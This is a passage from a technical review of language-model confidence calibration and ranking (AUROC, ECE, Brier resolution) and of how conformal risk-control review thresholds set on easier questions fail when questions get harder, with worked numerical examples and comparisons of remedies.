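Training roughly halved the calibration error but raised AUROC by only 0.07. A predictor can learn from graded examples that a model is usually overconfident, but identifying which answers are wrong is much harder, at least on question sets the predictor wasn't trained on.

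No method came first on both ranking and calibration, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe as a persistent trade-off. The best two methods support this weakly, because the one with the best calibration was only 0.002 behind the other on AUROC, far less than the variation between models.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, nearly all the methods had flat calibration curves, so higher confidence hardly meant higher accuracy. The curves for MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, were closer to the diagonal. AUROC was low on average, but the results don't establish that difficulty was the cause, since the subjects changed too. The 4,096-token limit may also have cut some of the longer solutions short. Experiments by Del and colleagues allowed 60,000 tokens. Agreement between repeated answers was not included because it required too much computation.

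### Calibration error as a guide to ranking

Comparing two mathematics tests shows the effect of difficulty more clearly, because the subject stays the same. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with one to nine billion parameters on GSM8K and the harder MATH. They balanced each sample so that half the answers were right.

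The paper's own score uses the model's attention weights to trace back from the answer's tokens to the earlier tokens that influenced them most. It then estimates the answer's probability while allowing for alternatives to those earlier tokens.

| Signal | GSM8K: AUROC | MATH: AUROC | MATH: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.574 | 45.1 points |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.609 | 0.742 | 48.1 points |
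| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 | 0.790 | 50.0 points |
| Agreement of five answers | 0.664 | 0.795 | 15.8 points |
| Attention-chain score | 0.613 | 0.695 | 25.8 points |

Every signal ranked answers better on the harder test. One likely reason, as with the AIME, is that questions within the test vary widely in difficulty. Length also matters, since wrong solutions tended to be longer and a longer text has a lower total probability. The advantage of the total-probability score shrank when right and wrong solutions were closer in length.

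The probability of the whole response has the worst ECE in the table and almost the best AUROC. It is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, so it is close to zero for every solution. Since half of the answers are right, its ECE is 50 points. It still ranks most right answers above most wrong ones. Stated confidence has a slightly better ECE but ranks answers barely better than chance.

Across the nine models, the correlation between the ECE and AUROC of the attention-chain score averaged −0.147 over the test sets, so lower calibration error barely predicted better ranking. But with only nine models per test set, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.35, and a moderate relationship is possible. The result also applies only to this score. When Li and colleagues varied the score's settings, the correlation was +0.489, so settings with better ranking tended to have worse calibration.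 Both results support reporting calibration and ranking separately.

Plaut and colleagues found a similar separation among 14 older chat models. The answer probabilities of more accurate models were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC), but their calibration error was not clearly lower (a correlation of −0.21). Falcon 7B got 29% of the questions right with an AUROC of 0.52, and GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right with an AUROC of 0.86. Weak models ranked their answers poorly, but all the models answered the same questions, so the results don't imply that a strong model's ranking gets worse on harder ones. Accuracy also doesn't fully explain the differences in AUROC, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B both got between 67% and 69% right but had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.62.

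### Ratings of effort and ability

Confidence might be the wrong thing to ask models about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence and six other things, including their effort, their ability to solve the task and how pleasant it was. The "standard" tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the "hard" ones included Humanity's Last Exam, competitive programming and obscure factual questions.

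The table gives the Brier split for six of the models. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counts as a prediction of success.

| Model | Confidence, reliability: standard → hard | Confidence, resolution: standard → hard | Effort, resolution: hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.013 → 0.150 | 0.018 → 0.043 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.007 → 0.046 | 0.026 → 0.045 | 0.054 |
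| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.025 → 0.120 | 0.022 → 0.044 | 0.058 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.010 → 0.117 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.027 → 0.122 | 0.006 → 0.023 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.064 → 0.248 | 0.009 → 0.011 | 0.050 |

All twelve models' confidence was worse calibrated on the hard tasks. Resolution rose for ten of them, but this may overstate how much more informative their confidence became. The figures pool tasks as different as expert mathematics and questions about people's emotions, so some of the resolution must come from recognizing the kind of task. Resolution also remained small. GPT-5.2 mini got about 38.5% of the hard questions right, which gives an uncertainty of 0.237, and its confidence accounted for 18% of that uncertainty. For Gemini the share was about 5%.

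Strict marking probably made confidence look less reliable on the hard tasks than it was. Answers to Humanity's Last Exam counted as correct only if they matched the official text exactly, so a confident, correct answer in different words would be marked wrong.

Effort had a higher resolution than confidence for all six models in the table. The rescaling can't explain this, because resolution depends on how a rating groups the answers, not on the numbers attached to the groups. A more likely reason is that the models used the whole scale for effort but mostly high numbers for confidence. Effort also had a lower calibration error, but that is weaker evidence, because ratings nearer the middle of the scale automatically fit a test with 30% or 40% accuracy better, as random numbers did on Humanity's Last Exam.

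On the hard tasks, the best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 6.7 points higher than confidence for closed models and 8.9 points higher for open ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. The effort and ability ratings were still useful after the researchers controlled for an outside rating of each task's difficulty, so the ratings probably contain more than a guess at the type of task.

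Effort ratings mostly lost their advantage when six models had to rate themselves before answering. The researchers ranked the questions by each rating and averaged the accuracy over every cutoff. Confidence did better than effort for four of the six models, and averaging confidence, effort and ability did better than confidence alone for five.

The models could also decline to answer in this experiment. When Claude was only told that it could decline, it did so on 0.6% of the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This rose to 36% when it first rated its confidence and 67% when it first rated the effort needed. Across all the tasks, its accuracy on the hard questions it answered was 35.2% after rating confidence and 39.4% after rating effort. But its effort ratings ranked the questions slightly worse than its confidence ratings. Thinking about effort made Claude more cautious,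 and that alone may explain the higher accuracy.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether difficulty affects AUROC after controlling for task type and model. They found no significant effect across all the tasks together, but they did find one among reasoning tasks alone, where errors were easier to predict on the less difficult tasks. Ratings also ranked answers better on tasks that mainly require recalling facts than on those that require multi-step reasoning.

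### Where ranking survives and where it weakens

The strongest evidence that confidence still ranks answers well on hard questions comes from sampling agreement in mathematics. In two independent studies, covering small chat models and larger reasoning models, sampling agreement ranked answers better on harder tests than on easier ones. Stated confidence can also rank answers as well on harder math tests as on easier ones. In the CREDO experiments, its AUROC was no lower on the AIME than on MATH-500. But all of these tests mix easier and harder problems, so the results don't show how well confidence ranks answers among the hardest problems alone.

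Stated confidence is much less dependable outside mathematics. It was close to chance at ranking errors on law questions, and o3's nearly flat curve on Humanity's Last Exam suggests a similar failure on expert questions. The subject may explain these weak results as much as the difficulty does. A wrong step in mathematics often leads to an impossible result, but a model may repeat the same mistaken reading of a legal rule without reaching a contradiction that reveals the error.

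The reasoning-task finding is the most direct sign that difficulty itself weakens ranking, but the hard and standard tasks came from different collections. The finding also conflicts with the higher AUROC on MATH than on GSM8K, unless MATH's wider range of problems explains that difference. The nine successes on open conjectures are too few to tell good ranking from chance.

Researchers could settle much of this by sorting a large set of similar questions by how often other models fail them, then reporting the slope and AUROC for each difficulty level. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, enough for several levels of 1,200 or more, but not enough to do this for every subject separately.

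## What happens to a review threshold set on easier questions

A team has to choose a review threshold on questions with known answers, but the model may later face harder ones. The error rate among unreviewed answers can then rise severalfold, while the review load changes much less.

Suppose a model produces a confidence signal for every answer. The signal follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. An answer passes without review if its signal is above the threshold *t*. If π is the model's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the unreviewed error rate is

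$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,[1-\Phi(t)]}{(1-\pi)\,[1-\Phi(t)] + \pi\,[1-\Phi(t-1)]}$$

### One threshold on an easy and a hard test

A threshold of 0.4 lets 73% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones pass without review. On an easy test with 90% accuracy, 5% of the unreviewed answers are then wrong. The table shows what the same threshold does to 1,000 answers on a hard test with 50% accuracy. In the last column, the model's signals also no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

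| | Easy test | Hard test, ranking kept | Hard test, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 653 | 363 | 363 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 34 | 172 | 363 |
| Unreviewed error rate | 5% | 32% | 50% |
| Review load | 31% | 46% | 27% |
| Share right among reviewed answers | 79% | 29% | 50% |

With the confidence ranking intact, the error rate among unreviewed answers rises more than sixfold, but the share of answers sent to review rises only from 31% to 46%. There are five times as many wrong answers, and a third of them still pass without review.

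The team can estimate accuracy from the review load alone if the two distributions haven't changed, because each 10-point fall in accuracy then adds about four points to the load. But when the ranking is lost, the load falls to 27%, and a team that still assumes the distributions are unchanged would wrongly conclude that the model gets everything right.

The reviewers' results are a better warning and require no extra work. On the easy test, 79% of the answers they check are right. On the hard test, this drops to 29% or 50%. Such a drop shows that the questions have become harder for the model, but not how many wrong answers are passing without review.

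Raising the threshold lowers the error rate on the hard test but sends many more answers to review. The second column below gives the confidence that a model calibrated on the easy test would state for an answer exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold | Confidence at the threshold | Unreviewed error rate, hard test | Review load, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 89% | 32% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 24% | 67% |
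| 2.0 | 98% | 13% | 91% |
| 3.13 | 99.2% | 5% | 99% |

Getting back to 5% requires a threshold of about 3.13, which only nine of the 1,000 answers pass. A model that writes its confidence in multiples of five couldn't express that threshold.

If the model's confidence no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones, no review threshold helps. Any threshold then passes the same share of right answers as of wrong ones, so if half of all answers are wrong, half of the unreviewed ones are too, whether the team reviews 10% of answers or 90%.

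In *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a threshold meant to keep errors at 10% failed badly when the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, which made every answer wrong. The threshold still let through 64% of answers from Qwen3-0.6B and 83% from Qwen3-4B.

### Guarantees and exchangeability

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The team picks a maximum error rate α, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, such as 5%. It then grades a calibration set of answers and tries many thresholds. For each one, it counts the answers that pass, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. This limit is the error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers would be δ. The team uses the most lenient threshold whose upper limit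 is at most α.

With 100 passing answers and four errors, the upper limit is 8.9%, which meets a 10% target. With five errors it is 10.2%, which doesn't. If there are no errors at all, the limit is

$$1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

so a team needs at least 29 error-free answers above the threshold to certify a 10% error rate, and at least 59 to certify 5%.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration answers and the new answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. This holds when both sets of questions are drawn at random from the same source. It fails when the new questions are harder, because errors are then more likely among the new answers.

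Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions. A threshold can meet a 10% error target overall and still let through errors at a much higher rate on hard questions.

### A test mix with more hard questions

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the mix of questions changes. They used 1,172 school science questions from ARC Challenge, with the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions randomly in half, used one half to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%, and measured the error rate on the other half.

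The questions were divided into easy, medium and hard thirds. The calibration set contained equal numbers of each, but half of the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy. The table shows how often the unreviewed error rate exceeded 10%.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix in both halves | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| More hard questions, difficulty from the model's own score | 47% | 32% | 15% |
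| Average error rate in that test | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| More hard questions, difficulty from another model's score | 31% | 36% | 39% |

This change in the mix is mild, and it does less harm than the 47% failure rate suggests. Qwen's average error rate was still just under 10%, so many of the failures must have been small. The threshold no longer left a safety margin, so about half of the trials exceeded the error limit.

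The thresholds also failed in 9% to 11% of trials when the mix did not change, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that they tested 100 candidate thresholds and chose the most lenient one that met the target, which gave many chances for one to qualify by luck. Saeed and colleagues avoid this problem by testing candidates from strictest to most lenient and stopping at the first one that fails.

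### Difficulty that the model's confidence already shows

A harsher test is to set the threshold on easy questions only and apply it to hard ones. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own score, this looked perfectly safe because no hard answers passed the threshold, and so no errors went unreviewed.

That result follows necessarily from how the easy and hard groups were defined. The easy questions were the third on which the model was most confident, and the hard ones were the third on which it was least confident. All the candidate thresholds came from scores in the easy group, so every answer in the hard group fell below them and went to review.

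The researchers then used another model's score to define the hard questions. Qwen3-4B was very confident in some of its answers to these questions, so those answers passed. Of these, 23.3% were wrong, more than twice the 10% limit.

A review threshold catches hard questions when their difficulty lowers the model's confidence enough. The errors it misses come from hard questions that the model answers with high confidence, and a test that defines difficulty by the model's own confidence doesn't count those questions as hard. Defining difficulty by which questions are hard for one small model is still imperfect, because people may not find the same questions hard.

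The opposite mistake, setting the threshold on harder questions, wastes reviewers' time. A threshold set on the hard third sent every answer to the easy questions to review, although accepting them all without review would have given an error rate of 0.8%.

### Thresholds moved to other datasets

Two scores that rank answers equally well can differ in how well their thresholds transfer. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds for Qwen3-0.6B on six familiar tasks, with a 10% target, and tested them on nine changed sets of questions. They trained the model three times, which gave 27 tests. One score was the probability of the chosen option. The other was a small classifier's estimate that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options. Both had an AUROC of about 0.75.

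The error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests with the plain probability and averaged 16.0%, compared with five tests and an average of 6.4% with the classifier. The researchers suggest that a probability of 60% means something different when there are four options than when there are 77, and that the classifier can adjust for this. Some of the improvement comes from accepting fewer answers, since 38% passed the classifier's threshold and 43% passed the plain probability's. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose error rate exceeded 10% in five tests with the plain probability and three with the classifier.

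No threshold could have let many answers through safely on two of the sets, one of messages from bank customers with 77 possible topics and one of financial posts with 20. Even among the 5% of answers in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident, between 30% and 60% were wrong.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds between datasets for finding names in text and for answering trivia questions. The error rate among passing answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and almost no answers passed in the other two. These were demanding tests, since the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions.

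Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after each graded answer. This cut failures from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25 when the data changed gradually, but the method again failed in 14 of the 16 transfers. The printed update rule lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which would let more answers through, so the results may not reflect how the method should work.

A new prompt can make a threshold unreliable even if the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, the error rate with the old threshold was 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of answers that passed fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style did not cause this problem, and the error rate was 7.8%.

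### A transfer that held

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, report thresholds that transferred more successfully. They set the thresholds on LongFact, which asks for long answers on 38 subjects, and tested them on FactScore, which asks for biographies. Averaged over five models, the error rate on FactScore stayed broadly in line with the target, especially when the target was low. The paper shows these results only as averages in a chart, so one model's successes could hide another's failures.

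The four open models generally made more errors on FactScore than on LongFact, so FactScore wasn't an easier test. The thresholds may have held for several other reasons.

The method splits a text into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim falls below the threshold, the model replaces the claim with a vaguer one. An exact date of birth might become a year, then a century, and finally be removed. This can make many wrong claims true, whereas a review threshold can only let a wrong answer through or stop it.

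The guarantee also counts errors differently. Goren and colleagues calculate the risk in their theorem over all the original claims, including those the method removes, which never count as errors. This makes the target much easier to meet. In the worked example, a threshold of 1.28 on the hard test would keep unreviewed errors to 5% of all answers and let 24% of answers pass, but 20% of the answers that pass would be wrong.

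The two datasets are also similar in that both require long factual texts, and the researchers used the same prompts and automatic fact-checker for both. A stated confidence of 80% is therefore more likely to correspond to the same accuracy in these two datasets than in a set of questions with four options and a set with 77.

The theorem requires exchangeable claims, so it doesn't cover a threshold set on easier questions and applied to harder ones. Claims from the same text may also be right or wrong together, in which case a calibration set of thousands of claims contains less information than the same number of independent claims would.

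### When no method can meet the target

If a model's overall error rate μ is above the target α, some answers have to go to review however good the confidence signal is. In the best possible case, every reviewed answer is wrong. If a share *p* of answers passes, then

$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$$

Solving for the review load, 1 − *p*, gives the minimum that Kotte derives:

$$\text{review load} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

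On the hard test in the worked example, μ is 50% and α is 5%, so at least 47% of answers need review. With an AUROC of 0.76, 99% do. The extra 52 points come from imperfect ranking and could be reduced with a better signal, but only a more accurate model or a looser target can reduce the 47%.

A team can calculate the minimum share of answers that need review before it tries any thresholds, using only the model's accuracy on a sample of the new questions. In Kotte's 16 transfers, this minimum ranged from 33% to 82%.

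Kotte also proves that if a team grades only the answers that pass, no method that ever lets an answer through can guarantee the target against every possible change in the questions. The questions may change at any moment, and the team finds out only after wrong answers have passed.

A method that was also given the correct result for every withheld answer, and so could check how a threshold would have performed before using it, met the target in all 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it let 65% to 97% of answers pass.

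Human review normally doesn't show how often answers above the threshold are wrong, because reviewers grade only the answers below it. When a new kind of question arrives, a cautious team could therefore send every answer to review and record which ones the old threshold would have passed. With a target error rate of 5%, the team would need at least 59 answers that would have passed, with no errors among them, before relying on the threshold again.

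### What abstaining costs at a given AUROC

The quality of the ranking largely determines how much review a strict target requires. The table uses normal signals as before, with 50% accuracy and a 5% target.

| AUROC | Share of answers that can pass |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.9% |
| 0.85 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 53% |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, made a similar estimate for a model that withholds its uncertain answers instead of sending them to a reviewer. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of correct answers was about 28%, and this loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies they reviewed on factual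 questions, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

These figures count errors as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. After the cut, the model answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. To get that 12% down to 5%, the model would have to discard far more of its correct answers, about 97% with the same simulated distributions and about 94% with normal signals that have the same AUROC.

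The simulation is almost perfectly calibrated, so the loss of correct answers comes from the ranking alone. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should give uncertain answers with a clear warning instead of withholding them. Human review also preserves the correct answers below the threshold, but someone has to spend time confirming them.

### Remedies and the labels they need

A team can regress correctness on confidence, with an intercept and a slope, to see which fault it has. Remedies differ in how well they address each fault.

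| Remedy | If only the calibration curve has dropped | If the ranking is lost | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a new threshold on hard questions | Restores the error rate, often with much more review | Shows that everything needs review | About 100 to estimate accuracy, often several hundred for a guarantee |
| Use separate thresholds by difficulty | Restores the error rate in each group | Shows which groups need full review | The same for every group, plus a difficulty label for each new question |
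| Review a fixed share of the least confident answers | Keeps the workload steady while errors rise | Doesn't help | None to run it, but graded hard answers to choose the share |
| Check random answers above the threshold | Detects the rise in errors | Detects the rise in errors | About 60 for a rise from 5% to 15% |

If the model's confidence no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones on harder questions, the team needs a different signal, such as agreement between repeated answers or confidence scores from a model trained to produce better ones. Until it has one, it has to review every answer to those questions.

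#### A new threshold from graded hard answers

If accuracy is the only thing that has changed, the team can calculate the new threshold with the log-odds correction from Bayes' rule. It needs graded answers only to estimate accuracy on the hard questions. With 100 graded answers and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on that estimate is about 10 percentage points.

A direct guarantee needs more labels because only the answers above the threshold count toward it. When Salem and colleagues moved from a harder exam to ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B's old threshold let 29% of answers pass. A new threshold based on 25 graded ARC answers let none pass. The share that passed was 28% with 50 graded answers, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500, which was about the highest possible.

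The earlier case was a model with 82% accuracy and a 10% target. In the worked example, with 50% accuracy and a 5% target, fewer than one answer in 100 passes the threshold. The team would have to grade about 6,800 hard answers to find 59 that pass.

A useful threshold also requires correct calibration labels. When Salem and colleagues made 5% of the labels wrong at random, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that passed fell from 85% to 57%. The threshold stayed safe, but with 10% of labels wrong it passed under 9% of answers, which made it nearly useless. A team using an expert exam with many errors in its answer key might therefore fail to certify any threshold, even for a good model.

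#### Separate thresholds by difficulty

Suppose half of the questions in the worked example come from the easy test and half from the hard one. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, a single threshold must be about 2.18, which sends 91% of answers to review. That threshold is too strict for the easy questions, where it gives an error rate of 1%, and too lenient for the hard ones, where it gives 11%. Separate thresholds of 0.4 for the easy questions and 3.13 for the hard ones give an error rate of 5% in each group and send 65% of answers to review.

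Salem and colleagues found less benefit from setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group. Separate thresholds prevented nearly all the failures for Qwen and Llama when the test contained more hard questions. But in five of six comparisons, a single threshold that let the same share of answers pass protected the groups about equally well, so most of the improvement came from letting fewer answers through. With their full method, which also corrects for testing several groups at once, the share of Qwen's answers that passed fell from 85% to 48%. The error rate was 1.8%, well below the 10% allowed.

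Their difficulty groups were calculated from the model's own score, so the group labels added no information to it. This is probably why separate thresholds added so little. In the worked example, the label shows which test the question came from, which the signal doesn't. Teams could use the topic, the exam level or another model's confidence in the same way, as long as they know it for each new question.

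Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input was from familiar ones and set a stricter threshold for the distant ones, but this barely changed the number of failures. Distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other.

#### A fixed share of the least confident answers

Reviewing a fixed share of answers makes staffing predictable, but it lowers the confidence threshold when questions get harder, which is when the threshold should rise. If the team in the worked example keeps reviewing the least confident 31% of answers on the hard test, 38% of the unreviewed answers are wrong, compared with 32% if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

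Reviewing a larger share of answers can work, as Salem and colleagues' comparison shows, but they used their other method's results to determine the right share. A team without those results would need graded answers to hard questions to choose the share.

A simple alternative is to set thresholds on two different collections of questions and use the stricter one everywhere. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, a threshold based on familiar tasks alone left four failures out of 27 for the smaller model and six for the larger. Using the stricter of two thresholds reduced these to three and two, but lowered the share of the larger model's answers that passed by about seven percentage points. The researchers noticed this alternative only after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

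#### Random checks above the threshold

Random checks are the only remedy here that directly measures the error rate among unreviewed answers, though they don't repair anything. A team could check 60 random answers that passed and raise an alarm if seven or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If it has risen to 15%, the chance of an alarm is about 82%. With 80 checks and an alarm at eight or more errors, these chances are 5% and 93%.

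Bigger changes take fewer checks to detect. If the error rate rose from 5% to 32%, as in the worked example, 15 checks with an alarm at three errors would detect the change about 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

These numbers apply to one kind of question at a time. If only a tenth of all questions come from the hard test, the overall unreviewed error rate rises from 5% to about 7%, and detecting that increase would take hundreds of checks. Sampling separately from each topic or source is better, particularly for any new one. An alarm doesn't show where the threshold should go, so the team would then have to grade hard answers on both sides of it.
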